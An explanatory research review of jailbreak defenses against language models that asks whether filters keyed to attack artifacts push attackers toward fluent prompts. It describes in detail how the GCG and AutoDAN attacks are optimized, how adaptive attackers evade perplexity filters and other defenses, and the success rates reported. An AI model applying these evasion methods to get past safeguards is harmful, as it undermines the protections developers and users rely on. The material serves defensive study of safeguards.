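# Do defenses that detect attack artifacts push attackers toward fluent, undetectable attacks?

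## What does it mean for a defense to exploit an attack artifact?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce content that its safety training or safeguards should block. Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for weapon instructions or malware, and many also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Some jailbreaks get past the training but look like nothing a person would type, so a program can block them for looking odd without working out what they ask for. But an attacker who learns what gave the attack away can try one that looks normal. If the normal-looking attacks also do more harm, the filter's owner might have been better off without the filter.

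*SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a jailbreak as an attacker taking a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model would refuse and transforming it into a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The attack succeeds if the model's response fulfills the intent of the original request. This test does not depend on $P_j$, since the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. So in every jailbreak, the attacker can vary the prompt while the aim stays the same.

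### The GCG attack and its gibberish

The standard example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of 20 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). A search program picks the tokens. Its goal is to make the model open its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request, and it measures progress with the loss

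$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $y^{*}$ is the agreeable opening. A lower loss means likelier agreement. In each round the program uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to small changes, to guess which single-token swaps might help. It tries a batch of them and keeps the best. After 500 rounds it stops. The rest of the answer does not figure in the objective at all, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on.

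Nothing in that formula rewards readable text. Readable strings make up a tiny fraction of all possible 20-token strings, so a search that selects tokens only for lowering the loss rarely finds one. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) likewise explains that the suffixes carry no concrete meaning because no term in the loss constrains fluency. However, Zou and colleagues found fragments of readable instructions in some of their suffixes, more often when they optimized over several requests and several models at once.

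GCG is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, as anyone can with an open-weight model such as Llama. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies, like an ordinary ChatGPT user. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds two categories, gray-box for partial knowledge and no-box for no direct access. Gray-box access matters a good deal for filters because an attacker may know the model well but know little about the filter. Most published attacks need only black-box access, according to Xu and colleagues. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized with knowledge of the defense it must pass. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) contrasts such attacks with the usual tests, which run a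 fixed list of old attack strings against a defense.

The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks isn't strict, because suffixes optimized on one model can also work on others. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 harmful instructions. They counted an attack on an instruction as successful if any of several suffixes worked. The attacks succeeded on 86.6% of instructions for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them.

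### Counting successes and false alarms

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behavior. Judging whether an attempt succeeded is hard. Many GCG studies have counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with using GPT-4o to judge the replies. On a small Qwen model, GCG's success rate was 93.3% when measured by refusal phrases and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o. On GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate judged by GPT-4o was only 4.0%.

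Models also give unsafe responses without any attack, so an attack's success rate means little without a baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems the same harmful requests, first plainly and then in jailbreak form. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the jailbreaks account for about 7.6 percentage points of the second figure.

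A defense should also be judged by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, a rate they considered too high for a service that simply dropped flagged prompts. Harmless text can also look unusual, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely causes of false alarms.

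### Artifact and payload

GCG's gibberish is an attack artifact, meaning a detectable by-product of how the attack was made that isn't needed for the attack's goal. The payload is the harmful content the attacker wants. (In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) instead use "payload" for the adversarial text itself.) An attacker who finds another way to get compliance can drop the gibberish, but dropping the payload defeats the purpose. Automated searches sometimes lose the payload by accident. A search for bare agreement could find a suffix that made the model ignore the request and do something harmless, so Zou and colleagues had the model's target opening repeat the request. This can happen even with precautions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG got two Qwen models to comply cheerfully, but on unrelated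 subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their harmfulness scores on the training requests were 0.049 and 0.026, out of a maximum of 1.

An artifact-based defense recognizes attacks by such by-products and not by the harm sought or produced. You can test whether a defense is of this kind by keeping the harmful request fixed and changing the text around it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a comparison of this sort. A perplexity filter on the input stopped most GCG attacks but missed suffixes made of more natural text, so it was responding to the artifact. A guard classifier (a separate trained model that labels text as allowed or not) responded to the harm in the model's answers, blocking 52% to 56% regardless of which of three methods produced the suffix.

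The reverse test puts a harmless request in the format of a jailbreak and checks whether the model refuses. It is also worth running on models without an added defense, because developers can train a model to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. Three of the five larger systems they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests, although jailbreaks are meant to elicit more. This could be because the jailbreak's style triggered refusals, the models were truly robust, they failed to understand the transformed prompts, or the automated judges made errors. The benchmark does not distinguish between these explanations.

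The difference between artifact and payload is one of degree. Gibberish is at one end, close to other traces of automated search. Pratap and colleagues note that the adversarial text usually occupies one compact stretch of the prompt and stops working when someone alters a few characters. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) adds abnormal activity inside the model to the list. The harmful aim is at the other end. Some features fall in between because an attack needs them in some form but not in any particular form. For example, a persona attack asks the model to play a character or work within a fictional frame. It can change the character and the plot, but it still needs some device to get past the model's training.

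Attackers can change even the wording of the request. When GPT-3.5 resisted some of the GCG prompts, one of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request by hand and got nearly all of them through. A conserved feature is a property that an attack cannot lose without losing its harmful function. Any other feature is an artifact, and its usefulness to a defense depends on how much extra effort attackers need to remove it, or how much less often their attacks succeed without it. A filter that detects an easily removed artifact delays attackers only briefly, but one that detects an artifact they can't easily give up may work for years.

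### Three claims in one question

Fluent attacks are jailbreaks that read as ordinary language and score as such on statistical tests. The idea that artifact-based defenses lead to fluent attacks combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers abandon a detected artifact | Attacks carrying the artifact become rarer once a filter goes live, and less so on similar systems without one | The artifact persists, or fades just as fast where nobody filters for it |
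| 2. They move toward fluent text | The replacement attacks score as ordinary language | The replacements are odd in some new way, such as ciphers or scrambled spelling, or fluent attacks were as common before |
| 3. They end up more dangerous than if the defense had not existed | The new attacks succeed more often, cost less or yield more harmful help than the old ones did with no filter in place | The new attacks merely recover the old success rate, or pay for fluency in effort or in worse answers |

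Claim 1 seems almost self-evident, and Zou and colleagues predicted something like it in 2023. They wrote that image recognition researchers had tried many detectors, and that attackers had beaten each one by attacking the detector and the model together. But an artifact can also disappear for reasons unrelated to any filter, which is why the comparison with unfiltered systems matters. GCG's 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B was measured without a perplexity filter, and a result that low might well lead an attacker to give up on suffixes anyway.

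*AttackEval* (2026) states claim 2: as defenses improve, selection pressure shifts attackers toward natural language. The study covers prompt injection, in which planted text makes a model set aside its instructions, and its evidence is correlational. More natural-sounding attacks succeeded more often against defenses that try to judge intent ($r \approx 0.71$), but the link was weak against simple keyword filters ($r \approx 0.21$). These correlations describe which existing attacks succeed, but they don't show whether attackers switch methods. They also fit poorly with the idea that detecting artifacts pushes attackers toward fluency, because the link was stronger for defenses that try to judge intent than for those that match keywords. Obfuscated attacks, which disguise their text, remained dangerous even against the best-aligned models in the study, so attackers have options besides fluent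 text.

Claim 3 is the hardest to establish because its baseline is having no filter at all. Suppose gibberish worked half the time before the filter was added, and fluent text works half the time afterward. The filter has failed, but nobody is worse off than without it, apart from the cost of running it. Moreover, an attacker who already knows every available method cannot gain by losing one; if fluent attacks had worked better, that attacker would already have been using them. A filter could still backfire if attackers had never looked for fluent attacks until it forced them to, and the search turned up something better than what they had. It could also backfire if fluent text gets past a second safeguard, such as a human reviewer who would have noticed gibberish.

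### How selection works

Selection pressure is a defense's tendency to make some attack types fail, so that others become a larger share of the attacks used. The shares can change without any individual attacker changing, so it helps to ask who is adapting.

Existing attackers may change method. The best behavioral data come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded accounts with instructions to a language model and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed the game's 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024. Players could read every attack made against them. Within a week they reused 10.0% of the texts that had broken their own defense, compared with 0.03% of comparable texts that were circulating but had never reached them. Near-misses, where the reply began like a success but did not count as one,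 spread about as poorly as plain failures. Reuse came mainly from people who were already attacking, not from newcomers. Defenders adapted too, and after they changed a broken defense, the success rate of attacks from the same family against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. This is a fairly pure form of selection, in which working texts are copied and the rest die out. But the game permitted attacks, and its defenses were written instructions rather than filters for strange text, so the data show how quickly selection can act on attacks but not whether it favors fluent ones.

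Unskilled attackers may drop out when a filter blocks them. If 80 of 100 attackers paste suffixes they found online and the other 20 write their own fluent prompts, a filter that makes the 80 lose interest raises the share of fluent attacks from 20% to 100%. There are now fewer attackers and none of them has learned anything, but anyone reading the logs would conclude that attackers had become more sophisticated. This selection effect makes claim 2 appear true while producing the opposite of claim 3. It may not last, because a fluent prompt is as easy to copy as a gibberish one, and the 80 can return as soon as one of the 20 posts a prompt that works.

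Researchers may invent new methods, and they respond to published defenses whether or not anybody has deployed them. Their incentives differ from a criminal's because a new attack can earn a publication even if an old one would have worked. Three years after GCG, and long after the publication of perplexity filters that can catch such attacks, some researchers were still improving attacks that are not designed to look natural. GCG has more than 30 descendants, according to *Claudini* (2026), which used AI agents to devise better search algorithms, starting from those methods and keeping an objective with no term for readability. Against an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 test queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier one.

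## How do filters for unnatural input work, and what do they catch?

GCG's suffixes are improbable as text, come at the end of the prompt and tend to stop working when a few characters change. Within about three months of GCG's publication, researchers had built defenses that exploit each of these properties.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a whole text:

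$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model had been guessing among ten equally likely options at each step. A perplexity filter computes this score for every prompt and flags those above a threshold. The check can be almost free, because a model computes these probabilities anyway in the course of answering, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out.

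An example with invented numbers shows the main weakness of scoring a whole prompt at once. Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/10 and gibberish tokens 1/10,000. An attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request. The request alone has a perplexity of 10, and the full prompt has

$$10^{(20 \times 1 + 20 \times 4)/40} = 10^{2.5} \approx 316$$

which is easy to spot. Now put the same suffix after 980 tokens of ordinary text. The perplexity is $10^{(980 \times 1 + 20 \times 4)/1000} = 10^{1.06} \approx 11.5$, and no sensible threshold separates 11.5 from 10.

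Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the whole prompt if any chunk's perplexity is too high. A 20-token suffix completely fills at least one chunk, wherever it starts. In the example, that chunk has a perplexity of 10,000, however long the rest of the prompt is. Google's Gemini team reduced the dilution by scoring only the text that an outsider controls, such as a retrieved email.

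### Setting the threshold

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests from the GCG paper. The filter therefore passed every AdvBench request without a suffix, leaving those to the model's own training. Across five models, at most 1% of GCG prompts got past the whole-prompt version of the filter, and none got past the windowed version.

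A defender can instead set the threshold by choosing a tolerable false-positive rate on harmless text. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) did this with 735 real user prompts, at rates of 1% and 5%. The attacks in that study try to make a model generate far too much text. They ask for nothing harmful, so a guard classifier flagged few of them. Perplexity can catch some attacks that a filter for harmful content misses. The perplexity filter flagged every successful prompt from a search that produced jumbles of characters from several scripts, but when the search used a language model to write its prompts, a third of the successful ones passed at the 1% setting.

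Even a 1% false positive rate can make most of a filter's alarms false when attacks are rare. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, a filter that caught all 100 would also flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, so 99% of its alarms would be false.

These false alarms affect some users more than others. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon can all score high. Misspelled English can too. A filter that flags 1% of prompts overall could flag a much larger share of those from a programmer who pastes in error logs, or from someone writing in a language that the scoring model predicts poorly.

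The rate of false positives also depends on the scoring model. On the same set of harmless instructions, Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model and 16% with Guanaco. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. A windowed filter has more chances to err because a single strange line can trigger it, though with two of the five models it flagged slightly fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter.

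### Adding length to perplexity

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) examined these false alarms in more detail. They generated 1,407 GCG strings in 50 hours of computing time and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

Some of the low perplexity scores came from strings that still ended in GCG's starting point, a row of 20 exclamation marks. These scored below 18 and were set aside because they did not work as attacks. All the remaining strings scored above 200. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which isn't quite the same as how natural it is. Nobody writes 20 exclamation marks in an ordinary request, but after the first few, another one is easy to predict.

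The harmless prompts were harder to deal with, as some scored ten times as high as the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 of these prompts, including questions about passages of text, coding instructions and real conversations with GPT-4. Many of the high-scoring ones were very short, and in a short prompt one unlikely token can raise the score a lot. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no score because there was no earlier token from which to predict them.

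GCG prompts are longer, since the suffix comes after a complete request. A second classifier therefore uses both perplexity and length in tokens. It was trained with LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. On the test data, the classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best simple perplexity threshold, which was about 1,000. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks with very few false alarms.

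The filter caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data, which had about the same perplexity as ordinary text. The paper states that the approach does not work on such prompts and would not be relevant to attacks generated to match the perplexity of human writing. This weakness was publicly known by the end of 2023, and it was still present in a 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, where a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks.

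### SmoothLLM: random edits and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on the suffixes' fragility instead. Without a defense, GCG succeeded in 98% of attempts on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring the rate below 1%. A defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt:

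1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, randomly alter $q$% of the characters, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting one continuous patch.
3. Run the model on every copy and use an automated judge to label each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the responses on the winning side.

With scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even with two copies and a tenth of the characters replaced, the rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

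SmoothLLM also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever $k$ or more of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single edited copy does not produce a jailbreak. The defense then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

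which is the chance that at least half of the $N$ copies come out safe.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many edits land in the suffix. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt means changing 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so an attack that breaks after two changes will almost always fail, while one that still works after a dozen will usually succeed.

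The vote then makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so it helps only when a random edit is more likely than not to break the attack. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99.4% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the vote stops it only 15% of the time, which is worse than the 30% from a single edited copy.

Real suffixes don't fit the assumption very well. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured attack success as they changed more characters, and found a gradual exponential decline that never dropped to zero. One of their fitted curves, for GCG on Llama 2, gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changes and levels off near 4%. They propose a weaker condition, that after $k$ or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A defender has to estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing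 particular attacks on a particular model. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it covers only attacks whose success rates decline like those of the tested attacks.

SmoothLLM also did better against fluent attacks than its theory suggests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, so there is no gibberish suffix to break, and SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't cover the attack. SmoothLLM still halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, it reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

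Even for harmless prompts, the service has to run the model $N$ times, and the model has to answer questions full of typing errors. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Heavier editing can also make the defense look worse at stopping attacks. When Robey and colleagues altered a large share of the characters, the model often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, which several common judges count as a jailbreak.

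### Erase-and-check: deleting the end of the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the suffix comes at the end of the prompt. Its procedure, erase-and-check, needs a separate safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

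Suppose an attacker adds a six-token suffix and $d$ is 10. The sixth deletion leaves exactly the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the procedure must block the attack, whatever the six tokens were. In general, for harmful requests $P$ and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big]$$

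where each function equals 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". Knowing about the defense does not help an attacker who stays within these limits. The rule that one alarm is enough makes the guarantee stronger than a vote would. With a majority vote over the same shortened versions, Kumar and colleagues proved, no guarantee could extend to suffixes longer than half of $d$.

Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts as a filter, had a guaranteed detection rate of 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model trained for the task, had a rate of 100% on 120 test requests. Measuring these rates required no attacks, because a filter's guaranteed rate is its accuracy on plain harmful requests.

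The deletions improve detection in practice. Without them, 20-token suffixes optimized with GCG against the DistilBERT filter made it label every harmful prompt safe. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions brought detection back above 90%.

On safe prompts, the procedure gave the right answer at least 97% of the time with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, and a shortened prompt may mean something different from the original. For example, removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" turns a harmless question into a harmful one. DistilBERT's training data therefore included shortened safe prompts. The test prompts were only 8 to 33 tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about pasted documents or long conversations.

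Guarding against adversarial text in other places takes many more checks. For a single block inserted anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try up to $d$ deletions at every position. For tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to try every combination, and the number of combinations grows roughly as $n^d$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. With DistilBERT, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

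Erase-and-check is only partly an artifact-based defense. Only its deletions depend on how the attacker built the prompt; its filter checks whether the request is harmful. If an attacker works the request into a story, the deletions may not uncover a plain request. The defense then catches the attack only if the filter flags some version of the story as harmful.

### Paraphrasing and retokenizing

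A defender can also try to destroy the adversarial text without detecting it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt and passed only the paraphrase to the target model. A paraphraser restates meaning, so it usually keeps the request and drops the gibberish.

| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
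| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

*Success rates for harmful requests in Jain and colleagues' test.*

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate to roughly that of plain requests. It helped little on Alpaca, which complied with nearly all plain requests anyway. The small improvement there came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful prompt because of its content, not its suffix.

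Paraphrasing lowered performance on harmless instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Jain and colleagues think paraphrasing makes most sense for prompts that a detector has already flagged, since a user whose harmless prompt was flagged by mistake would still get an answer.

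Retokenizing is a milder change that keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. A tokenizer normally builds common words and word parts by merging smaller pieces. Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips some of those merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". They hypothesized that attack suffixes depend on particular combinations of tokens.

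Retokenization worked less well than paraphrasing. Skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests with no attack added, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokenization, in which case the defense disrupts the safety training as well as the attack.

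### What each defense assumes

Most of these results come from tests on GCG. They carry over to another attack only if it meets the conditions in the table.

| Defense | Artifact used | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, whole prompt | Improbable text | Gibberish makes up enough of the prompt to lift its average above that of harmless prompts |
| Perplexity filter, windowed | An improbable stretch of text | At least one window scores higher than the windows in harmless prompts |
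| Classifier on perplexity and length | Improbable text in a fairly long prompt | The attack scores high at a length where harmless prompts rarely do |
| SmoothLLM | Fragility under character changes | Changing *k* or more characters of the suffix breaks the attack, and random edits usually change that many |
| Erase-and-check | Adversarial text that is separate from the request | The attacker leaves the request intact and adds at most *d* tokens where the procedure deletes, and the filter recognizes the bare request as harmful |
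| Paraphrasing | Dependence on exact wording | The adversarial text does not survive rewording, and the model refuses the request that remains |
| Retokenizing | Dependence on exact tokens | The attack needs particular token combinations, and the model still refuses harmful requests in unusual tokenizations |

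## What happens when the attacker knows about the filter?

GCG's loss did not reward readable text, so nothing in its search helped the attacks pass a perplexity filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can change the loss so that it does. Experience with image recognition suggested that this would be enough to defeat the filter.

Attackers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, and in the 2010s researchers built many detectors for these altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017) bypassed ten of them. According to Jain and colleagues, attackers have since broken such detectors both with full access and without knowing the detector's parameters. Because pixels can change by tiny amounts, an optimizer can follow the gradient towards a picture that fools both the classifier and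 the detector.

### Adding perplexity to the objective

Jain and colleagues tried the same approach on their own filter. They added a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is GCG's original loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ is low when the text is predictable. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary GCG, while setting $\alpha = 1$ optimizes only for predictable text.

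The optimizer could not find suffixes that both reliably evaded the filters and made the attack much more effective. At $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffix added little to the success rate of a plain request. Any larger weight made the attack useless, and as $\alpha$ rose, the success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with no suffix.

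Shorter suffixes did somewhat better, up to a point.

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

*Results at α = 0.1 with ten-token windows, from Jain and colleagues.*

An attack has to get past the filter and get the model to answer. If these two outcomes were independent, a 10-token suffix would achieve both about 17% of the time (0.52 × 0.32), and a 20-token suffix about 5%.

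The filter's main drawback was still its false-positive rate, not its weakness against informed attackers. That rate averaged 6.3% for whole prompts and 8.9% for windows.

Paraphrasing held up less well. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and optimized an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string, which would then have reached the target model intact. The attack required full access to the paraphraser, and they thought it would be much harder without it. They also tried to get past retokenizing with suffixes built from single characters, which have no larger tokens to break up. These mostly failed, and on Vicuna they succeeded 11% of the time against the defense, the same rate as plain requests.

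Jain and colleagues were surprised by how well the perplexity filter worked and attributed this to the difficulty of searching over text. An image attack can succeed after a single gradient computation, whereas GCG needs thousands of model evaluations, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. They did not claim that this difficulty would last, and wrote that text optimizers might or might not improve quickly.

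### Writing from left to right

In October 2023, within two months of two papers on perplexity filters, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented *AutoDAN*, an attack that used gradients, as GCG does, but produced readable text. They cited both papers and described the two defenses that seemed sufficient at the time: perplexity filters for gibberish, and blocklists for human-written jailbreaks, which were few and often posted online. They then asked what would happen if an automatic attack were "as interpretable as manual jailbreak attacks and bypasses perplexity filters".

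This is very direct evidence that a published filter led researchers to design a fluent attack, but fluent attacks might have appeared without it. Zhu and colleagues list several other automated attacks from about the same time that produced readable prompts. One of them, PAIR, uses a language model to write its prompts, so they would be readable even if there were no filter.

Zhu and colleagues also explained why adding a perplexity term to GCG had worked so badly. GCG can swap a token in any position, but changing an early word can alter the meaning of everything after it, so a swap that improves one part of a sentence can ruin the rest. A sensible word also does little for readability while the words around it are still gibberish. AutoDAN avoids the problem by writing its suffix from left to right, choosing each token before moving to the next, so it never has to turn gibberish into a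 sentence.

At each position, AutoDAN scores the candidate tokens on two things at once. In simplified form, the score of a token $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{text so far}) + w \,\log p(y^{*} \mid \text{text so far},\, x)$$

The first term is high if $x$ is a natural continuation. The second is high if adding $x$ makes the agreeable opening $y^{*}$ more likely. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two terms.

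The sum helps the attacker because natural language is much more predictable in some places than in others. After the word "by", many continuations are about equally natural, so the choice between them depends on the second term. After "by inject", nearly the only natural continuation is "ing". If "ing" has a probability of 0.99 and the next best token has 0.0001, their logarithms differ by about 9.2, so the other token would need an advantage of more than 9.2 in the second term to be chosen. The second term therefore affects the text mainly where many tokens are natural, and elsewhere the attack uses the most natural token. GCG with a perplexity penalty has the same two goals but no such way of finding the places where they don't conflict.

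Zhu and colleagues tested the attack against a perplexity filter with a threshold of 884, the level at which it flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts.

| Attack on Vicuna | Perplexity of the suffix | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

*Success on harmful requests not used in the optimization, from Zhu and colleagues.*

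In the second row, about a fifth of the attacks got through, which agrees with the earlier result. (On Guanaco, a more easily attacked model, the same method kept a 69.6% success rate.) Real user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, so the AutoDAN suffixes in the third row were more predictable than most of what people type. To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

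This made AutoDAN slightly less effective than plain GCG when there was no filter. The two attacks took about the same computing time for a single request, but AutoDAN's suffixes worked better on requests they were not optimized for. When the search used only one harmful request, AutoDAN succeeded on 77.6% of new requests on Vicuna, compared with 44.0% for GCG.

AutoDAN's suffixes also transferred to other models better than GCG's. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna alone and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service. AutoDAN got past the model's own refusals in 66.1% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 29.4% on GPT-4, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. Azure's filter on the model's answers reduced AutoDAN's rates only a little, to 58.9% and 28.9%.

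These transfer rates are probably too high, because they count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In a separate check, Zhu and colleagues labeled 200 replies from each model by hand. They found success rates of 56.8% on GPT-3.5 and 10.5% on GPT-4, compared with 73.0% and 23.5% under phrase-matching. The comparison also puts GCG at a disadvantage, since its well-known transfer to GPT-3.5 came from suffixes optimized on several models together.

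AutoDAN had more trouble with Llama 2, which had stronger safety training. At the weight $w$ that worked on the other models, its suffixes succeeded on only 11.3% of new requests. A higher weight raised this to 35.0%, but also raised the suffixes' average perplexity to 769, not far below the filter's threshold. So readability and success still conflicted, mildly on the weakly defended models and more strongly on Llama 2.

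Some of the suffixes placed the request in a fictional world, while others asked for an answer in another language or in a particular format. People had already found all of these techniques by hand, but the search had no examples of human jailbreaks to copy, and its only stylistic goal was predictable text. This suggests that a search restricted to ordinary language tends to use the same weaknesses that human attackers use.

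### Passing the filter without becoming fluent

AutoDAN's suffixes were far more fluent than they needed to be to pass the filter. The easiest way past a filter is often to change only the property it measures, and the resulting text may still be gibberish.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) replaced the vague goal of preventing harmful output with the precise goal of never writing the word "purple". This meant that a defense's failure couldn't be blamed on a bad definition of harm. They trained three models until none of them used the word on any of 285 test questions, including questions about mixing red and blue. GCG suffixes still made the models write it, but a perplexity filter then blocked every one of those suffixes.

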